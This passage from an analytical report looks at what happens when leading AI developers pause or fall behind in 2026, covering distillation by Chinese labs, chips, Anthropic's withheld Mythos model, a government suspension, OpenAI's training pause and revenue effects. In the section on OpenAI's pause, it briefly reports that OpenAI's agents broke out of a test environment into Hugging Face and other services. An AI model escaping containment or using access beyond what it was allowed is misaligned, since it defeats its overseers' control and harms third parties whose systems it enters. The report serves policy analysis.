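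The July denial is hard to believe. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers openly describing how they had used American models to make training data. One Alibaba team had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to help train smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment. The legal position is less clear. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider such use a breach of their terms of service. Toner (2026) called this a contractual violation in testimony to the US Senate. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property.

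Some Chinese companies probably gain much more than others from distilling American models. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. The worked examples used to train Olmo 3, an open model, came to 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek collected too little to make much difference.

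MiniMax was the heaviest user, but the Chinese models that first overtook American record scores in 2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. This suggests that a follower's progress depends on much else, though the evidence is weak because Anthropic could count only the use it detected of its own models.

The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3, and Lambert thinks that was too late to have made a difference. Both may be right, because Moonshot could have queried Fable 5 extensively without using much of its output to train K3.

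*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and that a cycle of distilling and then releasing models explains such a steady lag better than independent innovation does. But the lag would also be steady if followers read the leaders' papers and rebuilt their methods. Epoch AI offers another explanation, that the gap in computing power has probably not changed much either.

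A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation campaigns were serious but did "not fully explain" Chinese progress. Chan pointed to original work such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory and computing needed to process long texts.

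In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) doubts that losing access to American models would massively hamper Chinese developers, because they could pay Chinese experts to write examples or have a model learn from scratch. DeepSeek took the second approach in 2025, when it trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects only a temporary setback, which would be worst for the independent companies. Beren works for a company that also distils, so he is not a neutral source, but DeepSeek's experiment is strong evidence that distillation is a shortcut developers can do without.

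No published study seems to have measured how many months distillation takes off Chinese developers' lag. The closest estimate is a guess by Epoch AI that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing without closing it. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other training methods, so distillation alone accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

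Converting a saving in computing into months requires knowing how fast the computing needed for a given ability is falling anyway. A threefold saving is worth a year if that requirement falls threefold a year, but less than six months if it falls tenfold. These rates are only illustrations, but they show how wide a range of answers the evidence allows. Distillation could explain a large part of why the gap is narrow, but no one has shown that it is the main cause.

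### Open weights, published methods and people

A follower that downloads an open-weight model can train it further or train another model on its outputs, without buying access from its developer. American companies do this with Chinese models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Thinking Machines, another American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

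The weights usually come without the training data or records of failed experiments, so they are a limited guide to building something better. They may also be hard to use because of their size. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

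Published methods can help a follower build its own model. Sometimes knowing that something works is enough. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. The team's system scored about 80 on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90. When OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic took about two weeks to reproduce the basic method.

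Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that in each period since ChatGPT, one company has jumped ahead with a new kind of model and others have then worked out how it did so. By their measure, open models took eight and a half months to catch up with the first reasoning model and under five months with the first reliable agent. They say the catch-up time has halved each period, but three periods are weak evidence of a trend.

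A follower that knows how a method works still has to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

Followers can hire people who know things that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. But staff move in both directions, and the leaders can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so hiring may well help the leaders more than the followers.

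Theft can transfer secrets much faster. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished model without training it, but would still need chips to run it and the skill to build the next one. The stolen copy would also soon be out of date.

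Followers also benefit as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs a dollar today would cost about 28 cents in six months. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance that leading models had reached a year or less earlier. Falling costs bring older abilities within reach of many more people, but they do much less to close the gap between followers and leaders, because the leaders' costs fall too.

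### Chips

Most followers lack computing power. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Chan. Export controls keep the best American chips out of China, and Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. The older machines they use yield fewer working chips at a higher cost. Even so, Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and the factories aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term but not to stop it.

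Distillation doesn't remove this limit. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's view that large-scale distillation takes substantial computing power, and the reinforcement learning that follows takes more. Blocking distillation is also difficult. A rival's question looks just like a customer's to the company selling access, and *DistillGuard* (2026) found that altering a model's answers to make them less useful for training generally doesn't prevent distillation. Interconnects concludes that restricting chips would slow Chinese developers far more than trying to restrict distillation would.

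Chinese developers have worked around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the rentals by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these rentals entirely.

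A follower's lag grows between releases. If Moonshot released models every twelve months instead of every six, its average lag would be three months longer, even if each new model came as close to the leaders as before. With less computing power, each model would probably be further behind at release. But total loss of access is the worst case, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in how Washington judges the rule.

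### What a paused developer could use

A leading developer that paused would be in a much better position to catch up than Moonshot. It would keep its chips, data, customer feedback and staff who had recently built one of the world's best models. It could also train new models on the outputs of its earlier ones. Its main problem when it restarted would be finding out what its rivals had learnt during the pause.

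A developer that paused could not lawfully catch up by distilling from most of its rivals' models. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. The restriction would probably hurt a paused leader less than it hurts a Chinese start-up, since distillation mainly saves computing power and a leader has plenty. It would matter most if rivals had developed models that could do a new kind of task, where even a few thousand good examples save time.

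A paused company could lawfully learn from Chinese open models instead of its rivals' closed ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes the oddity that an American developer may learn from Kimi but not from GPT or Claude. If Chinese developers have distilled American models, the paused company would indirectly get some of what it could not take directly from its rivals.

A developer that paused would still have access to published methods, rivals' products and job applicants. It could use its rivals' models as any customer does and see what they had become able to do, which would be enough to show its researchers what to work on. But researchers who wanted to keep building might leave during the pause and take what they knew to a competitor.

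Rivals can make it harder to catch up by publishing less, or by releasing a weaker model and using the stronger one only themselves. A paused developer would then learn little about the stronger model except through people who had worked on it.

### How much lag a pause adds

A simple formula shows how much depends on what the paused developer can learn. Let s be the share of its rivals' progress during the pause that reaches it by the time it restarts. Then

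added lag = pause length × (1 − s).

If nothing reaches the paused developer (s = 0), a six-month pause adds six months of lag. If half does (s = 0.5), it adds three months, and if four fifths does (s = 0.8), it adds 1.2 months. This is in addition to any lag the developer would have had without pausing.

The formula assumes that the developer makes no progress during the pause and afterwards moves as fast as its rivals, and that the pause doesn't change the rivals' pace. A developer that stopped only its large training runs could still improve its data and test ideas on small models, so it would lose less. Rivals might speed up to exploit the pause, or slow down because they had one fewer competitor to learn from.

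Nobody has measured s. The steady Chinese lag doesn't show that it is high, because Chinese developers keep pace through both borrowing and their own work, and the lag doesn't reveal how much each contributes. They also train models continuously, whereas a developer that had paused would have to put months of other people's advances to use after restarting. The formula assumes that it could do so immediately. If this took an extra month, the added lag at s = 0.8 would be 2.2 months instead of 1.2.

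The time rivals wait before releasing a model could matter more. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5, the version for general sale. OpenAI waited 218 days with GPT-4. If rivals hold every model back for four months and nothing leaks before release, a developer that pauses for six months will have seen only the first two months of their progress by the end of the pause, so s is at most one third and the added lag is at least four months. If the pause lasts less than four months, the developer sees none of the progress rivals made during it. Some of the progress it hadn't seen would reach it later, as rivals released their models.

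Open-weight models put a rough limit on how far behind a developer can fall during a long pause. If the best open models are six months behind the leaders, a developer that has paused for a year can download one and be about six months behind instead of twelve. After a six-month pause, the same models would only match what the developer already had, so they would not help it catch up. If open models were only three months behind, as in Raschka's estimate for December 2026, a six-month pause would leave the developer about three months behind. Public scores probably overstate how good these models are, so the real limit is somewhat higher. The limit also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models, and Alibaba already keeps its strongest ones closed.

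## What happened to developers that held back or fell behind?

Two leading developers held back by choice in 2026. Anthropic kept a finished model off the market in the spring, and OpenAI suspended part of its training in the summer. In between, a US government order took Anthropic's two newest models offline. As far as anyone can measure, neither developer lost its place near the front because of these interruptions. But the longest lasted nine weeks, and each stopped only part of the developer's work. Evidence about longer gaps comes from companies that fell behind without meaning to. Google, xAI and Meta were each at least seven months behind at some point and later made up much of the distance, while the French developer Mistral was almost 18 months behind in February 2026.

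| Episode | What stopped | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | General sale of one model | 7 April to 9 June | Internal use, access for about 40 organisations, sales of other models |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers' access to two models | 12 June to 1 July | Sales of all other models |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research, all products |

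### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. More than 40 organisations got access so that they could secure their own code and open-source programs. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported his estimate and cited a source who said OpenAI was already finalising such a model.

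OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on short hacking tasks. It succeeded on the expert-level ones 71.4% of the time, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that the defenders' head start was "disappearing faster than expected".

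That was premature, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's partners had a stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the stronger version completed the company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

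The overall gap between the two models is easier to judge from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of building working attacks. It puts the partners' version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). Allowing for the 16 days between the two launches, Mythos Preview led its nearest rival by about three and a half months of ordinary progress. That is less than Graham's six months but much more than the first comparisons suggested.

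OpenAI had very probably overtaken Mythos Preview by the end of the summer. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 1 September, reported that the company's next model, Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test on which CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so the size of the margin is doubtful. But Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model on sale, on 20 more recently disclosed browser flaws. Anthropic's lead in browser attacks therefore lasted about five months at most. Withholding the model had little to do with the loss of that lead, since OpenAI was finishing its own before Anthropic announced anything.

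Anthropic's sales show no sign of damage from the nine weeks. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 billion on 6 April to $47 billion in early May, according to company statements that a reader collected in a forum thread, *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, about 144% more than in the first quarter, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In April, Anthropic also passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, with 34.4% of the businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company, compared with OpenAI's 32.3% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026).

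Anthropic might still have earned more by selling Mythos immediately. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, on general sale. By late August, Fable 5 accounted for about 11% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's products, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). If Mythos had sold equally well during the nine weeks without reducing sales of Anthropic's other models, second-quarter revenue would have been about $1 billion higher. The loss was probably smaller because many buyers would have spent less on the other models, though Mythos, without a close rival in April, might have sold better than Fable 5 did in August. Anthropic also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

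Even the $1 billion figure assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have sold the model. In its technical report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it did not release the model generally because of the large increase in capabilities. But Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version. By late April the White House was also urging Anthropic not to widen access, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's own caution could therefore have cost it well below $1 billion, and perhaps close to nothing.

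Defenders got some benefit from the delay. Epoch counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 large organisations and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Part of that rise must be due to the extra money Anthropic and others were spending to find flaws, because older models were already good at finding them.

### A government order takes Fable 5 offline

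Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give them information on how to carry out a cyberattack. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models but promised that access to its other models would not change (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). After two weeks, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

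A developer that pauses voluntarily can choose a time when it would lose little. Anthropic had no such choice in June, and it lost its flagship product in launch week. The episode is therefore a harsher test of lost sales than a voluntary pause would be. It provides much less evidence about lost capability, because Anthropic already had the models and the order did not require it to stop training new ones.

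OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber while Fable 5 was offline. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. The difference means little, since Epoch suspects that the best models have essentially reached the highest possible score. OpenAI's more important release, GPT-5.6, went on general sale in July, when Fable 5 was back online.

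Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Before the order, Anthropic had forecast revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter and an annual rate above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It beat both forecasts despite the June slowdown. Some investors had hoped for $80 billion by July, but GPT-5.6 and cheaper models could explain that shortfall as easily as the order could.

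Fable 5's later share of sales also gives a rough idea of the direct loss. At the May rate, Anthropic was earning about $129 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. If Fable 5 would have made up 11% of total sales, with its own sales included, its absence cost about $300 million, less than 3% of the quarter's revenue. The loss would be smaller if some customers used Claude Opus instead.

Few customers seem to have left Anthropic altogether. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the August figure at 43.8%. These counts don't measure how much each business spent, so a customer who moved half its work to OpenAI would still count as Anthropic's. Slash, another financial company, analysed card payments. Its *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports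 that Anthropic retook the lead in spending from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead in June. That fits a temporary switch, but Slash's customers may not be typical, and OpenAI could have been ahead for other reasons.

Besides three weeks of lost sales, investors had to worry that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice, as it had just shown. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts from before and after the order. The central forecast of annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the bad outcomes became worse. Before the order, FutureSearch saw a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic's stock-market value would be below $750 billion 90 days after its shares began trading. After the order, the one-in-ten figure fell to $627 billion, and it recovered to about $720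 billion once the order ended. The estimated chance of a share sale by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. These are a single forecaster's judgements. The share sale took place on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the forecast's central date.

Anthropic told investors that similar orders could follow and could seriously harm its reputation. Its prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), that phrase refers to events in February, not June. In February, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

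The conditions of Fable 5's return may have hurt Anthropic more than the model's 19-day absence. New safeguards sent some cybersecurity questions and routine coding to the weaker Opus 4.8, and users complained that the model had got worse. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that data retention rules imposed by the government had also held back adoption. A voluntary pause would not by itself subject a developer to such conditions.

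Anthropic's growth then slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. The suspension explains little of the slowdown, because it was over by the first day of the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', to the data retention rules, and perhaps to a seasonal dip. Nolan adds that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast by ordinary standards.

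### OpenAI suspends part of its training

OpenAI's pause is the only one of the three episodes in which a developer stopped improving its models. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of four other services. OpenAI first stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs then continued under stricter controls, but OpenAI delayed the largest planned run until 28 August.

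On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. Under the company's safety rules, a model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI therefore paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Work on products continued during the pause.

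Anthropic, which was only weeks away from OpenAI in capability, did not slow down in response. Four days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the two companies might now be on different release schedules, just as both were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models advanced beyond its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

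OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not quantified either. The only published figure comes from experts who told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the breach. That estimate excludes idle time, engineers' work and any sales lost because later models were delayed.

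The new monitoring continues to use computing after the pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used for monitored inference, which means running models rather than adjusting their parameters. The effect on total computing is smaller, because much of what a developer does is not monitored inference. But most of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, so the overhead there could come close to the full 20%. In the extreme case, ten weeks of work would take twelve on the same chips, a delay as long as the two-week pause, and the delay would keep growing after that. OpenAI could buy more chips to make up for this, and a rival that adopted the same safeguards would have the same overhead.

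Sales figures from the summer show almost nothing about the losses from the pause, because a halt in training affects sales only when the models it delayed would have gone on sale. OpenAI's revenue from business customers grew 32% in July alone, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and Hammond reports that its total annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter by late August. The growth came mainly from GPT-5.6, a model that was already finished. Ramp's data, however, show OpenAI underperforming in both July and August.

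The pause may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior people who worked on safety and ethics had recently left the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed if OpenAI had not paused. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that pausing can help a developer keep researchers as well as drive them away.

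OpenAI, which had paused, released Astra in September, and by October the model shared first place on Epoch's ECI scale with Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, which had not paused. The tie is only weak evidence that the pause did little to set OpenAI back. At the usual rate, two weeks of progress are worth about half a point, and six weeks are worth 1.6. A pause would have to last more than seven weeks before the lost progress exceeded the two-point error in a single score, so OpenAI's score would have looked much the same whether it lost all of the time or none of it.

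OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so any delay from the longest part of the pause would have affected those versions rather than Astra itself. It would be hard to infer a delay from their release dates, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when it had planned to finish them.

### Developers that fell months behind

Companies that fell behind by accident have had to close much wider gaps. Google is the best-known case, though it fell behind partly through restraint. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had given the public only limited access. It then spent more than a year catching up. xAI started from nothing in 2023, when OpenAI already had GPT-4. Meta was near the front in the summer of 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B, then fell far behind. It set up a new AI laboratory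 in 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed.

The estimates below use Epoch's scores to show how far each developer trailed between the spring of 2024 and February 2026. They compare a developer's best released model on a given day with a straight line through the leading scores, which rose by about 15 points a year. A developer can be ahead of this line if its model scored higher than the trend predicted. The last column uses Epoch's later results and measures the gap from the actual leaders, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

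| Developer | Furthest behind the trend | Closest to it, or ahead | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.7 months (September 2024) | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | Joint first in October |
| Anthropic | 7.1 months (February 2025) | 1.2 months behind (February 2025) | Joint first in October |
| Google | 7.2 months (May 2024) | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | Level with Claude Fable 5.1 in October |
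| xAI | 11.5 months (April 2025) | 1.0 month behind (July 2025) | About 6 months behind in August |
| Meta | 19.5 months (February 2026) | 5.0 months behind (July 2024) | About 6 months behind in August |
| Mistral | 17.8 months (February 2026) | 4.6 months behind (July 2024) | No comparable figure |

Each of the three leaders of late 2026 had been more than five months behind at some point in the previous two and a half years. Google went from 7.2 months behind to slightly ahead within a month, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. Its position has gone up and down since, from the top of the ECI in November 2025 to just below Kimi K3 the following August.

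These recoveries were less sudden than they look, because a developer's public lag builds up between releases and drops all at once when a new model comes out. Anthropic went from 7.1 months behind to 1.2 in February 2025, but it had been building the new model for some time, out of public view. A developer that had really stopped training would have no such model to release.

xAI's 11.5 months probably includes some of the same effect, because its own users had been able to try Grok 3 since February 2025, before other companies could build on it. Still, xAI got from its founding to within about a month of the front in little more than two years, though it didn't stay there.

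Meta's case is more informative, since a gap of 19.5 months is far too long for release dates to explain. Six months later, and roughly a year after setting up its new laboratory, Meta had cut the gap to about six months with Muse Spark 1.2. It first had to reorganise and hire, which a leader that paused would mostly not need to do. But Meta was also spending heavily on chips and researchers throughout, and it had an enormous advertising business to pay for them. Google had the same advantage. Mistral, a much smaller company, was slightly closer to the front than Meta in July 2024 but then fell nearly as far behind as Meta had.

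A company with that much money can cut a lag of a year or more to about six months, but neither Meta nor xAI had closed the remaining gap by August 2026. Catching up in capability also doesn't automatically bring customers back. In July, only 4% of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying xAI, a tenth of Anthropic's share, even after xAI's fastest growth in a year.

None of these companies stopped work, and no leading developer has halted training for six months or more. A leader that halted for six months would lose about 7 points of progress on the ECI, even if it then resumed at full speed. In August 2026, that was the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and losing that much would have put the leader behind Kimi K3.

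## What does a lag of some months cost a company?

For a company the size of Anthropic, a three-month pause might cost about $7 billion in sales and a twelve-month pause nearly $90 billion. Most of either loss would be missed growth rather than existing revenue. Both figures depend heavily on how fast customers leave a developer that has fallen behind and how fast they return. Nobody has measured either rate in a real pause, because the interruptions of 2026 were too short or too partial.

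Anthropic's finances are the easiest to quantify of any AI developer's because it had to disclose its accounts before selling shares in November 2026. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By 31 October its annualised revenue was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). OpenAI plans to list in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and has not yet published similar accounts, so it is hard to compare its cash with its computing bills. In the spring Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). June figures imply a value of about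 $852 billion for OpenAI (PitchBook, 2026, *Anthropic*).

### Customers who leave and customers who return

OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a model every 51 days on average, by Cloutier and colleagues' count, so a three-month pause spans about two releases and a twelve-month pause about seven. Each release is a brief chance to win customers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that new models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models, gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly brought in new users, while others mainly took users from competing models. A paused company loses only growth when a rival's release is of the first kind, but it loses existing revenue when the release takes its users.

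A company that releases late may also miss the most loyal customers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that some groups of early users stayed far longer than those who came later. One likely reason is that early users arrive with a job no previous model could do, and once a model does it, they have little reason to switch. If so, a pause would hurt a company most if a rival used the time to release a new kind of model.

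One sign of how easily customers can move is whether they already use more than one model. Fradkin found that many applications use several at once, but more recent figures make the practice look less widespread. In OpenRouter data running to April 2026, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and the median application sent all its work to one model. Using several is more common among people who use chat assistants. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more assistants, and the average was 2.8. The respondents were unusually keen on technology, so the general public probably uses fewer.

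OpenRouter's data also show how fast the leaders can lose share. In mid-2025 closed models handled about 80% of its tokens, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers handled 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two figures cover slightly different groups of models, and OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than almost anyone else. The leaders' usage was still rising in absolute terms, but most of the growth had gone to other models.

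Large companies are harder to dislodge. PitchBook argues that a benchmark lead halves in six to 12 months but that switching costs last, because customers have built Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work after Kimi K3 beat it on their own tests. Anthropic's contracts protect it much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

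Anthropic's growth also comes mostly from existing customers. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the year. If the retention figure covers all customers, those from a year earlier account for nearly three quarters of current revenue. Much of the damage from a pause would therefore come from customers who stayed but stopped increasing their spending, so counting only lost customers would understate it.

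When customers can switch models in a day, a developer that pauses can lose them quickly but also win them back quickly later. A bank that has spent six months building Claude into its systems will probably sit out a short pause, but if it does leave, it will be slow to return because it would have to do that work again. There is little evidence that customers return. Anthropic regained the lead in spending among one financial company's customers in July, once Fable 5 was back on sale, but xAI, which had almost caught up in capability in mid-2025, still had few business customers a year later.

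### Prices, investors and staff

A developer with an ageing model can keep customers by cutting prices, but this is expensive. Anthropic takes in a little over $2 for each dollar it spends on computing. If it cut prices by 20% and sold the same amount, it would take in about $1.60, and its margin over computing costs would fall by about 40%. Some customers were pressing for lower prices even when Anthropic was ahead. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

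Investors have paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, which valued it at about $1.75 trillion, nearly 22 times its annualised revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated that someone buying at $2 trillion would earn 11% to 14% a year over ten years if revenue in the next year were $193 billion. If it were $82 billion, they would earn 2% to 4.5% a year, less than a US government bond pays. Anthropic was already taking in $81 billion a year by October, so the low case means growth stops, which is roughly what a long pause could cause.

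Anthropic's shareholders would find it hard to prevent a pause they disliked. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh its shareholders' returns against its stated public purpose. But shareholders can sell their shares, and if that lowers the share price, raising money becomes more expensive.

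A lag also makes it harder to keep staff. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so the value of most of their holdings still depended on the share price. A sharp fall would make a rival's offer more tempting at a time when researchers had less to build. A pause might persuade other employees to stay, as one observer thought OpenAI's did. There are no good figures for either effect.

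### The chips still have to be paid for

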